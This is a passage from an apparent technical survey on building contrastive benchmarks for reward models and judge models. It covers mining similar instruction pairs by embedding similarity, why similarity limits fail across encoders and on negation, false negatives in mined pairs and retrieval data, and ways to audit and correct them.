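Shen and colleagues applied the band to four public datasets in which people had ranked the responses to each instruction. StackExchange has questions and answers from a network of websites, WMT has machine translations, RealSumm has summaries of news stories, and the Twitter dataset has paraphrases of short messages. Each instruction consists of a task prompt and an input, such as a request to summarise followed by a news story. The table that introduces the datasets shows one mined pair from each, but omits the task prompts and the number of pairs.

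The StackExchange pair is close to what an expert would write. Both questions ask for the three primary colours in a type of colour model. The answer is cyan, magenta and yellow for subtractive models, which describe mixing inks, and red, green and blue for additive models, which describe mixing light.

The two stories in the RealSumm pair are very different. One is about Mary Ann Diano, who lost her home on Staten Island in the storms of October 2012. The other is about Denise and Glen Higgs, a couple from Devon who had nearly given up hope of having a child after Glen's cancer treatment.

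Word overlap makes the difference measurable. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Counting the words in the printed examples gives these values.

| Dataset | The two inputs | Overlap of inputs | Overlap of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Primary colours in subtractive and in additive models | 0.82 | 0.17 |
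| Twitter | Two messages about EJ Manuel and the draft | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| WMT | Two German sentences about an earthquake that killed 410 people | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| RealSumm | The storm victim and the couple from Devon | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Shen and colleagues print only the openings of the news stories and summaries. The openings of the two stories share only the words "was" and "and", though the full texts would share more everyday words. All four pairs passed the same filter, so each must have a SimCSE similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. Shen and colleagues describe their pairs as "lexically similar", which fits the colour questions but not the news stories.

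It is unclear why the news stories scored so high. Both are human-interest stories about people who lost hope, and an encoder may well respond to the theme and genre. It also isn't clear from the published description whether the encoder read the task prompt together with the story. If it did, every pair in the dataset shared some text, which may also have raised the scores.

The answers vary just as much, so pairs from the same band can produce both hard negatives and trivial ones. The two WMT translations report an earthquake and the same death toll, so a grader has to notice that only one source sentence mentions a tsunami. The colour answers share only "are" and "and", but each names three colours, so either could plausibly answer the other's question. The summary about the couple from Devon names none of the people or places in the story about Staten Island, so a grader could reject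 it by comparing names.

### Why a limit doesn't carry over to another encoder

A cosine similarity of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Encoders commonly learn from comparisons, in which a text should end up closer to a matching text than to a non-matching one. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, for example, tuned encoders with the loss

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n))}\big)$$

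where $a$ is the embedding of a starting text (the anchor), $p$ that of the text that should be close to it, and $n$ that of the text that should be further away. As in the ranking loss for reward models, only the difference matters. An encoder that gives 0.9 and 0.7 has the same loss as one that gives 0.4 and 0.2, so training of this kind doesn't fix the general level of the scores.

Blair and colleagues asked whether embeddings of political opinions reflect agreement or only similar subject matter. One of their examples shows how much similarity scores can vary. The anchor text argues that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. They compared it with a text that keeps the wording but reverses the opinion ("illegal", "a place") and with one that expresses the same opinion in new words. They measured similarity with the encoder sentence-T5-XL, with the same encoder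 after tuning, and with a projection of its embeddings fitted to people's votes on the topic.

| Text compared with the anchor | Original | Tuned | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, opposite opinion | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Same opinion, new wording | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The band [0.75, 0.9] would keep both pairs under the original and tuned encoders but neither under the projection, even though the texts are the same in all three cases.

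Limits from different studies are just as hard to compare. *SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) treated two dictionary-style definitions as describing the same sense of a word if their similarity was above 0.5, reasoning that 0 means not similar and 1 means perfectly similar. By that standard, every pair in Contrast Instructions would have the same meaning. The two rules don't conflict, because *SemBench* used a different encoder, EmbeddingGemma, on a different kind of text, but it would be a mistake to apply one project's limit in the other.

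Anyone who changes the encoder has to choose the limits again, for example by reading sample pairs at several levels of similarity and noting where they stop being rewordings and become different requests. A change of dataset probably requires this too, since the same band gave such different results on questions and on news stories. The capped rule also needs a new cap, because the cap depends on the scale of the scores, even though the order of the neighbours doesn't.

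### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

The upper limit works only if two requests with the same answer are more similar than two requests with different answers. The opinion example doesn't meet this condition, because the original encoder gave the reversed opinion a similarity of 0.87 and the reworded one 0.82. Any limit low enough to exclude the rewording would also exclude the reversal.

Blair and colleagues tested whether this happens regularly. They took 875 opinions that people had written in surveys and on online discussion platforms, and had GPT-4o write two versions of each. One reversed the opinion but kept much of the wording, and the other kept the opinion but changed the vocabulary. An encoder is right if it places the version with the same opinion closer to the original. They also ran an easier test on pairs of real statements that a participant had rated. In this test, the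 encoder is right if it places the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's own text. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

| Encoder | Real statements (%) | Rewritten opinions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |

In about 94% of cases, BGE did not place the reworded opinion closer to the original than it placed the reversed one. In those cases, no upper limit on similarity could discard the rewording and keep the reversal.

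The rewritten opinions are extreme by design. On a separate set of 2,000 texts that Blair and colleagues used for training, the reversed versions had an average word overlap of 0.70 with the original, while the versions with the same opinion had 0.12. When they asked GPT-4o to express the opposite opinion in different words, the overlap was also 0.12. Few natural datasets would contain many pairs whose wording is so misleading about their meaning. In the real discussions, people approved of the statements most similar to their own about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar ones. The assumption behind the upper limit is therefore reasonable on average, but it fails for the near-identical pairs that a contrastive benchmark needs.

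Blair and colleagues explain the failure by dividing each embedding into a part that carries the opinion and a part that carries everything else, such as topic and wording. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of two dot products:

$$\cos(a, x) = a_S \cdot x_S + a_\perp \cdot x_\perp$$

Here $S$ marks the part with the opinion, and $\perp$ marks the rest. Suppose the opinion accounts for 9% of each embedding's squared length. A text that differs from the original only in having the opinion exactly reversed has a similarity to it of −0.09 + 0.91 = 0.82. A text with the same opinion but new wording, where the rest contributes only three quarters of its maximum, has a similarity of 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.91, or about 0.77. The reversed text is closer to the original because the opinion is such a small part of the embedding.

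This weakness is partly useful for mining similar requests with different answers. If an encoder's output barely changes with the word "not", it places "Which mammals lay eggs?" and "Which mammals do not lay eggs?" close together, which helps a program find the pair. But their similarity may be too high. At 0.95, the program discards them as rewordings of one question, even though they are a better pair for the benchmark than most of those it keeps.

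The comparison of four encoders did not include SimCSE or INSTRUCTOR, so their error rates could be higher or lower. SimCSE may make fewer errors because its training, as Blair and colleagues describe it, uses sentence pairs from natural language inference and pushes contradictory sentences apart. They imitated such training by tuning sentence-T5-XL on examples in which wording and opinion changed together. Its accuracy on the rewritten opinions rose from 48.3% to 59.3%, so ordinary training on contradictions probably reduces the problem without removing it. Tuning on 750 examples in which wording and opinion conflicted raised accuracy to 80.0%. The same method worked less well for BGE, which reached 32.8%.

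These measurements cover only reversed opinions. Changing a number or swapping two roles often leaves even more of the wording intact. If the cube in LLMBar's example had side length 5 instead of 4, the two instructions would have a word overlap of 0.85, and the correct answer would change from 96 to 150. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have an overlap of 1. If shared wording raises the similarity of reversed opinions, it should also raise the similarity of these pairs, but Blair and colleagues did not test this.

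In the PAWS experiments, BERT classified most sentence pairs with swapped roles as paraphrases until it was trained on some. Sentence encoders may also miss these swaps. The task is, if anything, harder for them, because they embed each sentence separately, while BERT processed both together and could compare them word by word.

### Searching by words and mixing sources

Before embeddings became common, search engines ranked texts by the words they shared with the query. BM25, the standard method, gives more weight to rare words. Word matching needs no trained encoder, and a word overlap of 0.7 means the same thing in every project. It would easily find the colour questions and would be less likely to pair the two news stories, whose openings share only common words.

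Word overlap even separates Blair and colleagues' rewrites better than the encoders do. The average overlap was 0.12 for thorough rewordings, 0.70 for reversed opinions and 0.91 for light rewordings, so selecting pairs with an overlap around 0.7 would find many reversals and few rewordings. However, GPT-4o wrote these texts on request, and overlap would separate real requests less cleanly. This selection would also exclude the two earthquake sentences, which are a good test of translation but have an overlap of only 0.25.

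Since each method misses pairs that another finds, a program can draw on several. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, did this for a neighbouring problem. Coding agents can load "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task, and a search model has to find the right one in a pool of about 80,000. To train this model, Zheng and colleagues had a language model write 37,979 task descriptions, each for a known skill, and gave every description ten wrong skills:

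- four that an encoder placed closest to it
- three that BM25 ranked highest
- two from the same category as the correct skill
- one chosen at random from another category

Different authors often publish skills that do the same job, so some of the skills treated as wrong were actually correct. Zheng and colleagues removed candidates that had duplicate names, a text overlap above 0.6 (measured on three-word sequences), or an embedding similarity above 0.92. This removed about 10% of the skills treated as wrong. As a result, the share of test queries for which the model ranked a correct skill first rose by 4.0 percentage points. The main test had 75 queries, so this is a difference of about three queries, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

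The same experiments show that the choice of text to embed can matter more than the choice of encoder. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters ranked a correct skill first for 56.0% of the queries when it embedded each skill's name, description and the beginning of its full text. When it embedded only the name and description, this fell to 18.7%. For an encoder with 8 billion parameters, the figure fell from 64.0% to 25.3%. A similar choice arises in mining when an instruction consists of a short prompt and a long document, as in RealSumm.

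### Ranking the candidates by difficulty

SemBench uses no similarity limits to choose its wrong answers. It tests whether a language model understands the different senses of a word. The model gets one dictionary definition and writes a sentence that uses the word in that sense. It then writes a new definition from that sentence alone. An encoder compares the new definition with the original and with the wrong answer, a definition of another sense of the same word. The model passes if its definition is closer to the original.

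To control the difficulty, Zubillaga and colleagues ranked the word's other definitions by their cosine similarity to the original. They used the most similar definition as the distractor in the hard version, one from the middle of the list in the medium version, and the least similar in the easy version. A fourth version used a randomly chosen definition. They made 1,000 English pairs at each level and report that the levels accurately reflect the task's difficulty.

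This method uses only the order of the candidates, so it works with any encoder, whatever the scale of its scores. It needs no upper limit on similarity because the dictionary's editors have already decided that the senses differ. Preference data come with no such guarantee, and the most similar instruction in a large dataset is often the same request.

Ranking also needs enough candidates. The English words in SemBench's random version have about six senses on average, but the Basque words have about two. A word with two senses has only one possible distractor, so every level has to use the same one.

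SemBench uses the same encoder to pick the distractors and score the answers. In the hard version, the encoder has to distinguish between the two definitions it rates as most similar, so some failures may come from the encoder rather than the language model. Contrast Instructions avoids this problem because it uses SimCSE only to select the pairs, and the reward model under test does the scoring.

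### Asking a language model to write the neighbour

A language model can also write the similar instruction. Zeng and colleagues used this method for another 92 items in LLMBar, the GPTInst subset. They gave GPT-4 an instruction and asked for a different but highly relevant one. The correct response to the new instruction had to look as much as possible like the correct response to the original but be wrong for the original. This prompt describes a hard negative directly, whereas an embedding search compares only the instructions, not their answers.

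In the printed examples, GPT-4 kept each sentence and replaced a phrase with a related one. "How do I initiate an interesting conversation with a stranger I just met?" became a question about politely ending one. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" became one about "bigger fish to fry", and "what can you do for me?" became "what can't you do for me?" Zeng and colleagues noticed this pattern and concluded that the GPTInst pairs are less varied than those in the Neighbor subset, where the instructions come from real collections. A judge model could do well on GPTInst by learning to detect one kind of change.

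GPT-4 did not always meet the requirements. For example, one original question was why people feel remorse when they perceive their actions as immoral, and the new one was why they feel guilt when they believe their behaviour is unethical. These questions are so similar that a good answer to one would largely answer the other.

Another original instruction is an age puzzle. When the speaker was 14, he was twice as old as his sister, and the task is to find his age now that she is 14 (the answer is 21). In GPT-4's version, the speaker was half as old as his brother when the speaker was 14, and the brother is now 14. The brother would have been 28 then, so the puzzle makes no sense. Zeng and colleagues also tried ChatGPT, the weaker model at the time, and it almost always failed at the task. Current models are far more capable, but the remorse example suggests that someone should still check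 whether the two answers really differ.

A more detailed prompt can produce more variety. Zheng and colleagues had a language model write 780 extra skills to make their search test harder, using three strategies. Some of the new skills were from the same field as a correct skill but solved a different problem, some used the same technology for another purpose, and some were too general. For a task that needed speech turned into text, for example, one new skill synchronised subtitles with a video. The additions increased the pool by only 1%, but all eight search methods they compared ranked a correct skill first less often. The drop ranged from two to five of the 75 queries and was largest for BM25.

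## Difficulty against false negatives

Any method of finding similar instructions needs an upper limit on similarity. A higher limit admits pairs that differ in a single word or number, which are the hardest for a grader, but it also admits more pairs that ask for the same thing in different words, so either answer would be right for both instructions. A lower limit removes most of these rewordings, but many of the remaining pairs have so little in common that a grader can find the right answer by counting the words each answer shares with the instruction.

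In the invented example about RAM, lowering the upper limit from 0.9 to 0.85 removes the false negative and keeps the ROM question. Lowering it to 0.79 also removes the ROM question, leaving only the question about how much RAM a laptop needs. That question is easy because any grader can tell an amount of memory from the expansion of an acronym.

### A pair whose answers are nearly interchangeable

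The EJ Manuel pair in Shen and colleagues' Twitter data is a false negative inside the band, or very close to one. Each message's answer would nearly do for the other. The slangy message's answer, "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked", correctly states the central fact of the message that names the draft, though its tone is too familiar and it omits the year and the league. Neither answer is the best paraphrase of the other message, but calling either wrong is harsh.

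Even a very crude grader gets such a pair right. The table below counts the distinct words that each instruction shares with its own answer and with the other answer in its pair, using the examples that Shen and colleagues print.

| Instruction | Shared with its own answer | Shared with the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| EJ Manuel, slangy message | 6 | 5 |
| EJ Manuel, message naming the draft | 9 | 5 |
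| Primary colours in subtractive models | 3 | 1 |
| Primary colours in additive models | 1 | 2 |
| News story about the storm victim | 8 | 3 |
| News story about the couple from Devon | 16 | 1 |

A grader that picks the answer sharing more words with the instruction is right five times out of six. The news stories are easy for it because the summaries repeat the names. Its only mistake is on the additive colours, where the label is beyond dispute but choosing correctly requires some knowledge of colour. These are only three pairs chosen for print, so the proportions mean little. But they show that an item's difficulty is separate from the soundness of its label, since the same band can contain an easy item with a doubtful label and a hard item with a sound one.

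### The audit with tools

Shen and colleagues checked their labels by having three of the authors judge 100 randomly selected items without search engines or other tools. Their majority vote, which provides the human score in the main results, had a response consistency of 82.8%, so it differed from about one label in six. Either many labels were wrong or the judges didn't know enough to answer.

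In an appendix, Shen and colleagues repeated the test and let the judges use search engines and tools such as Google Translate. They also gave the items to GPT-4. The table gives response consistency in per cent.

| Dataset | People without tools | People with tools | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 81.0 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| WMT | 89.0 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Twitter | 83.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| RealSumm | 78.0 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
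| Average | 82.8 | 96.3 | 95.5 |

Instruction consistency also rose, from 81.7% to 96.1%, and GPT-4 reached 96.0%. Most of the disagreement in the first test therefore came from the judges, not the labels. The gain on translations is easy to understand, since a judge who can't read German can hardly assess them without a translator. The 18.5-point gain on RealSumm is harder to explain, because a judge who matches summaries to a news story has everything needed on the page. Perhaps the judges took more care the second time, or were different people.

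Shen and colleagues give no sample size for the audit with tools. One verdict on each of 100 items per dataset would produce whole percentages, so a figure such as 93.2% must come from a different number of items or from an average over several judges. With 100 items, the standard error of the StackExchange figure would be about 2.5 points.

They conclude from the scores above 90% that the benchmark is correct, but the scores show only that its labels usually identify the better match. The judges chose between two options, and GPT-4's prompt asked which combination of instruction and response people would prefer, so neither task tested whether the losing answer was acceptable. A judge who sees both EJ Manuel answers can pick the labelled one by its tone, and the item then counts in the benchmark's favour even though many readers would accept the alternative.

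### Estimating the ceiling

The audit nevertheless allows a rough estimate of how many items are false negatives and of the highest score that a perfect grader could reach. Suppose that a share $f$ of the items are false negatives and that a perfect scorer, who finds both answers equally good there, picks the labelled one half the time. On all other items it is always right. Its accuracy is then

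$$a = (1 - f) \cdot 1 + f \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

If people with tools make no scoring mistakes, their average of 96.3% implies that $f$ is about 7%. The same calculation gives about 14% for StackExchange (from 93.2%), 8% for Twitter, 7% for RealSumm and 1% for WMT. GPT-4's 95.5% is less than a point below the estimated ceiling of 96.3%, so the benchmark has almost no room to show that another judge is better than GPT-4 was.

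These are estimates, not measurements, and they depend on two assumptions that pull in opposite directions. People with search engines still make mistakes, especially on technical StackExchange questions, and every mistake on a sound item makes $f$ look larger than it is. They may also recognise the intended answer to a false negative by its tone or wording, which makes $f$ look smaller. If judges err on a share $e$ of the sound items and choose the labelled answer to a false negative with probability $q$, then

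$$f = \frac{1 - e - a}{1 - e - q}$$

| Assumption about the judges | $f$ from 96.3% | $f$ from 93.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, and chance on false negatives | 7% | 14% |
| Mistakes on 2% of sound items, and chance on false negatives | 4% | 10% |
| No mistakes, and the labelled answer on three quarters of false negatives | 15% | 27% |

Shen and colleagues report only the totals, not which items people and GPT-4 each got wrong. A list of those items would help distinguish wrong labels from judges' mistakes, because errors on the same items probably come from the labels and errors on different items probably come from the judges.

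### Distorted comparisons between models

A share of false negatives lowers some scores much more than others. If a model scores $t$ on the sound items and is at chance on the false negatives, it scores $(1-f)t + f/2$ overall. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{a - f/2}{1 - f}$$

With $f$ at 7.4%, the correction raises the LLaMA-7B reward models' score only from 53.6% to 53.9%, so bad labels can't explain why those models scored so close to chance. The correction matters far more for high scores. It raises GPT-4's score from 95.5% to 99.1%, and would raise a score of 91% to 94.3%. A model with that score would make twice as many errors as GPT-4 before the correction, but more than six times as many on the sound items.

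If every model is at chance on the false negatives, the models' ranking stays the same and only the gaps between their scores shrink. The ranking can change when one model has some way of guessing the label. If 14% of a dataset's items are false negatives, a careful grader that gets 95% of the sound items and half of the false negatives right scores 88.7% overall. A grader that matches words and gets 90% of both kinds right scores 90%. The word matcher scores higher because counting words leads to the labelled answer even when both answers are acceptable, as it does for the EJ Manuel pair.

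### False negatives among top search results

Researchers who train search models have faced the same problem on a larger scale. These models learn from queries, each paired with a passage that answers it and several that supposedly don't. The hard negatives usually come from the top of a search engine's results, with no upper limit on similarity, after removing the passages that annotators marked as relevant.

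*RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) used MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Bing's search logs and 8.8 million passages. Annotators had marked an average of only 1.1 passages per question as relevant. When Qu and colleagues read the top results for 100 questions by hand, they found that about 70% of the unmarked passages among them were relevant or highly relevant. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second result was an unmarked passage that explained the conversion.

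To remove such passages, Qu and colleagues used a stronger model, a cross-encoder, as a filter. It processes the question and passage together, as BERT did with the PAWS sentence pairs, which is slower than comparing two embeddings but more accurate. They kept a passage as a hard negative only if the cross-encoder gave it a relevance score below 0.1. In their own manual check, more than 90% of the labels chosen with this cut-off and a matching one for relevant passages were correct.

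The filter also made the negatives easier. After filtering, the sample negative for the megahertz question was the 14th-ranked result, which describes megahertz and gigahertz as measures of processor speed. For a question about the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the filter replaced the top result, which contained the right answer, with the ninth, which covers ultrasound measurements of the tendon in children.

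This trade-off was worthwhile for training. The search model scored 33.3 without hard negatives, 26.0 with unfiltered ones and 36.4 with filtered ones, on a scale where 100 means that a relevant passage always comes first. The increase from 33.3 to 36.4 is a gain of 9%. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, lists a gain of 12.1% on MS MARCO in its table on the effect of removing false negatives. That figure compares the complete RocketQA system with an earlier system, ANCE, so it also includes the benefit of extra training data and more negatives per training step.

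Five years later, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, searched for false negatives in a popular collection of training data. GPT-4o-mini read each query with its relevant passages and hard negatives and flagged any negative that seemed relevant. GPT-4o, which was more accurate but about eight times as expensive, then rechecked the flagged negatives. According to their text, up to 56% of the MS MARCO queries had at least one false negative, against about 3% in SciDocsRR, a dataset about scientific papers. Their table lists 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO queries (67%), and they don't explain the difference.

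Those percentages count queries, and each MS MARCO query has 25 hard negatives. Across the seven datasets, 58% of the affected queries had just one false negative and 19% had two. If MS MARCO follows the same distribution, roughly 4 to 7% of its individual hard negatives were false. This is the rate to compare with a contrastive benchmark, where each instruction has a single wrong answer. It is far below the 70% in RocketQA, but Qu and colleagues looked only at the top results and used human judges. The rate depends on where in the ranking the negatives come from, and it varies too much between datasets for any of these figures to predict the rate for pairs of instructions.

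### Has anyone varied the band?

Studying the trade-off would require mining pairs at several levels of similarity and measuring, at each level, how well graders do and how often the supposedly wrong answer is acceptable. Shen and colleagues report results for only one band of similarity. They vary a similarity threshold between 0.75 and 1.0, but only in RewardFusion, their method of averaging a response's score with those of similar training examples. None of the search studies described here measures both quantities across a range of limits.

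Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Matters*, come closest. They had language models write four wrong passages for each query, ranging from very similar to hardly similar. The average cosine similarity to the query, measured with their encoder, was 0.881 for the hardest level, 0.857 and 0.845 for the middle two, and 0.793 for the easiest. One query asks for the Latin name of sodium that explains the symbol Na. The hardest passage gives Kalium, the name for potassium, and the easiest is about salt in cooking.

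Pan and colleagues then trained encoders on one level at a time. The two middle levels gave better results than either extreme, although training on all four in order of difficulty worked best. This suggests an optimum between easy and hard negatives for training, but not necessarily for benchmarks. Pan and colleagues did not measure how many of the passages treated as wrong were acceptable answers. They attribute the poor results at the hardest level to the inability of a model early in training to tell such passages from correct ones. In a benchmark, items that a weak model fails are desirable as long as the labels are right.

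*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, a method that draws negatives of moderate similarity from the results ranked near the relevant passage. According to this survey, such negatives are more informative and less likely to be false negatives. A similarity band follows the same reasoning but uses fixed lower and upper limits instead of the relevant passage's position.

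### Removing false negatives from mined pairs

Four remedies are available to someone who builds a contrastive benchmark, and they differ in cost and in the errors they make.

| Remedy | Cost for 1,000 pairs | False negatives it misses | Sound pairs it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower band | almost nothing | rewordings with few shared words | pairs that differ in one word or number |
| Comparing the two reference answers | almost nothing | requests with many good answers | pairs whose answers differ in one word or number |
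| Language model as checker | a few dollars | those the checker misjudges | hard pairs that confuse the checker |
| Manual review | about 30 hours | few, if reviewers can look things up | few, if reviewers can look things up |

Lowering the upper limit on similarity is easy, but it discards the pairs that make the benchmark useful, because changing one number alters an instruction less than most rewordings do. Search researchers have tried a limit that adapts to each query. Thakur and colleagues describe a version that drops any candidate scoring above 95% of the known relevant passage's score. They object that this assumes false negatives always score above that limit, while in practice the scores vary from query to query.

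**Comparing the reference answers.** Two instructions with the same answer are probably the same request. Checking for this would remove the pair that asks for the full name of RAM, because both answers are "Random Access Memory". The check works best for short factual answers. Qu and colleagues make this point about search, where earlier systems removed false negatives by looking for the short answer in the passage, which is not possible when a question calls for an explanation. A loose match is riskier than an exact one because it could treat "The surface area is 96" and "The surface area is 150" as the same answer, although they contradict each other. Comparing answers can also miss duplicate requests. Two people who ask for a name for a cat may get "Biscuit" and "Luna", which share no words but suit both requests. Among the four printed pairs, the two EJ Manuel answers have the highest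 word overlap, at 0.33. A cut-off at 0.3 would remove only that pair, but the margin is small because the earthquake translations, a sound pair, are at 0.26.

**A language model as checker.** A language model can check whether the answer to one instruction would also satisfy the other, which the audit left open. This is affordable for a benchmark. In May 2025, GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Thakur and colleagues. Checking 1,000 pairs in both directions, with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens per check, would have cost about $13. Cost is a bigger obstacle for training sets. *Condenser* (2021) puts the cost of relabelling with a cross-encoder at thousands of times that of mining, and Thakur and colleagues considered GPT-4o too expensive for datasets of more than a million queries. They suggested open models instead, which *ARHN*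 (2026) has since used to relabel hard negatives.

Accuracy is the weaker point. Thakur and colleagues had three people judge 670 pairs of a query and a hard negative, drawn from the cases in which GPT-4o had found at least one false negative. They measured each model's agreement with the human judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32 and GPT-4o scored 0.39. When a query asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o wrongly accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. But GPT-4o correctly disagreed with the dataset on a query asking when the leading professional ice hockey league began. The passage marked as relevant gives 1997, the founding date of one team, while the supposed negative gives 1917.

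Smaller specialised models are not a safe substitute for larger ones. Thakur and colleagues tested six rerankers, models that re-order search results by relevance, against GPT-4o's labels. The best reranker for each dataset found only 52.5% of the false negatives in a dataset of financial questions and 63.8% in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. GPT-4o's labels also contain errors, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o more than accuracy.

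Discarding doubtful cases is one way to make a checker more reliable. In *DIVER*, Sun, Long and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate how useful a document was for a query on a scale from 0 to 10. They kept documents above 6 as relevant and those below 4 as negatives, and discarded the rest. They told GPT-4 to deduct points if the time, place, subject or object didn't match, details that sentence embeddings tend to miss. The EJ Manuel pair would probably score in the middle of such a scale, so a benchmark filtered this way would lose it.

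Using a model under test to filter the items also risks circularity. If Shen and colleagues had removed every item on which GPT-4 disagreed with the label, GPT-4 would have scored 100% on the rest. The items it got wrong include false negatives, but probably also valid items that were too hard for it. A benchmark for judge models therefore needs a checker that is not one of the models under test, and preferably not closely related to any of them.

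**Manual review.** At two minutes a pair, which is within the range Gardner and colleagues report for writing an edit, reviewing 1,000 pairs takes about 33 hours. Reviewers need a search engine and time to use it, because people without tools disagreed with one label in six. They also need to judge the wrong answer by itself, not just say which answer is better. To save reviewers' time, it is probably best to have them read only the pairs that the other remedies flag, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because the flagging will miss some false negatives. In the procedure of Thakur and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o never saw the cases that the cheaper GPT-4o-mini had passed.

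### The debiased contrastive loss

Instead of finding the false negatives, one can subtract their expected effect. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) does this for the training of encoders, which moves the embeddings of matching items together and those of other items apart. The "other" items are usually random draws from the whole dataset, and some of them happen to match. If a share $\tau^+$ of all items match an item $x$ and a share $\tau^- = 1 - \tau^+$ don't, the distribution of the data is a mixture:

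$$p(x') = \tau^+ p_x^+(x') + \tau^- p_x^-(x')$$

Training needs samples from $p_x^-$, the items that really don't match, but only $p$ and some known matches are available. Rearranging the mixture expresses $p_x^-$ through these two. The loss then becomes

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)}}{e^{s(x,x^+)} + N g}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\tau^-}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,u_i)} - \tau^+ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x,v_j)}\right)$$

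Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, $x^+$ is a known match, the $u_i$ are $N$ random draws, and the $v_j$ are $M$ further known matches. The ordinary loss uses only the average over the random draws. The correction term $g$ subtracts the expected contribution of hidden matches from this average, then divides by the share of true negatives. A lower bound on $g$ keeps it from going negative when the samples are small. Suppose 10% of items match, the average over random draws is 2.0, and the average over known matches is 6.0. Then $g$ is (2.0 − 0.1 × 6.0)/0.9, or about 1.56, so the loss pushes the random draws away from $x$ less strongly than it would at 2.0.

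The corrected accuracy $(a - f/2)/(1-f)$ has the same form. It subtracts the average contribution of the false negatives and divides by the share of sound items. Both corrections leave the individual false negatives in place, and both need the false-negative rate as an input. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) notes that the original method assumes one rate for all data, and lets the rate vary between samples instead. *I-Con* (2025) argues that the terms of the loss are no longer probabilities after the subtraction, and builds the uncertainty into the labels instead.

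Mined pairs violate the method's main assumption because a program selects them for similarity rather than at random. The share of matches among them is higher than in the whole dataset and probably rises towards the upper limit of the band. For a benchmark, the rate therefore has to come from a sample of the mined pairs. If reviewers read 200 of them and find that 7% have an answer marked wrong that is acceptable, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which is good enough to correct an average score. The correction assumes that every model scores at chance on the false negatives, but a model that matches words does not, so removing those items is safer for ranking models.

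## Attaching answers, filtering items and the shortcuts this adds

Once a program has found two similar instructions, someone has to supply the answers. If one source writes the right answers and another the wrong ones, a grader may be able to tell them apart by style alone. Filtering the finished items can add more clues to the right answer or bias the test against particular models.

### The cube with side length 4

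Zeng and colleagues built the cube item in LLMBar's Neighbor subset from two similar instructions. The target instruction, from the Alpaca collection, gives the side length as 4, and the retrieved neighbour is the general question about a cube's surface area.

LLaMA-7B, a small language model that they had tuned to follow instructions, answered the target instruction with "144". For the wrong answer, they took Alpaca's existing answer to the neighbour, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written. It explains the calculation in two full sentences and ends with the formula 6s². At this stage, "144" counted as right and the formula as wrong.

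The item then passed an automatic filter, and Zeng and colleagues checked it by hand. A cube with side length 4 has six faces of area 16, so they corrected the answer from 144 to 96. In the finished item, a judge model has to choose the bare number "96" over 38 words of explanation.

The explanation is a hard negative because it stays on topic and contains the correct formula but never gives the number the user asked for. It also contains a slip, the instruction to multiply the side length "by itself twice", which taken literally gives 64.

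### Weak answers marked right, strong answers marked wrong

Zeng and colleagues deliberately used a weak model to write the right answers in the Neighbor subset. The wrong answers come from stronger sources: text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, human volunteers in OpenAssistant and ChatGPT in ShareGPT. The wrong answer therefore tends to be more polished than the right one, and a judge that picks the more polished answer will do worse than chance. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) later used the same arrangement in *OffsetBias* to make training data for judge models, with GPT-4 as the stronger writer.

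Shen and colleagues, by contrast, took both answers in each pair from the same dataset, and either can be the right or the wrong one.

For example, suppose a reward model gives the answer "Random Access Memory" 3 points for general quality and a fuller answer about ROM 5 points, then adds 1 point to whichever answer fits the question. On the RAM question, the right answer gets 4 points and the wrong one gets 5, so the reward model fails. On the ROM question, the right answer gets 6 and the wrong one gets 3, so it passes. Its score would be 50% on a benchmark that includes both questions. Under the Neighbor subset's design, the benchmark would include only the RAM question, where the right answer is the one with the lower quality score, and the reward model would score zero. If it added 3 points for fit instead of 1, it would pass both tests.

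A score near 50% on Contrast Instructions and a score far below 50% on Neighbor can therefore come from the same behaviour. When each answer appears in both roles, differences in quality cancel out over many pairs, and even a small bonus for fit should lift the score slightly above 50%. This makes Contrast Instructions suitable for testing whether a reward model uses the instruction at all. LLMBar tests whether fit to the instruction outweighs the appeal of a more attractive answer, which is closer to the task of judging a weak chatbot against a strong one.

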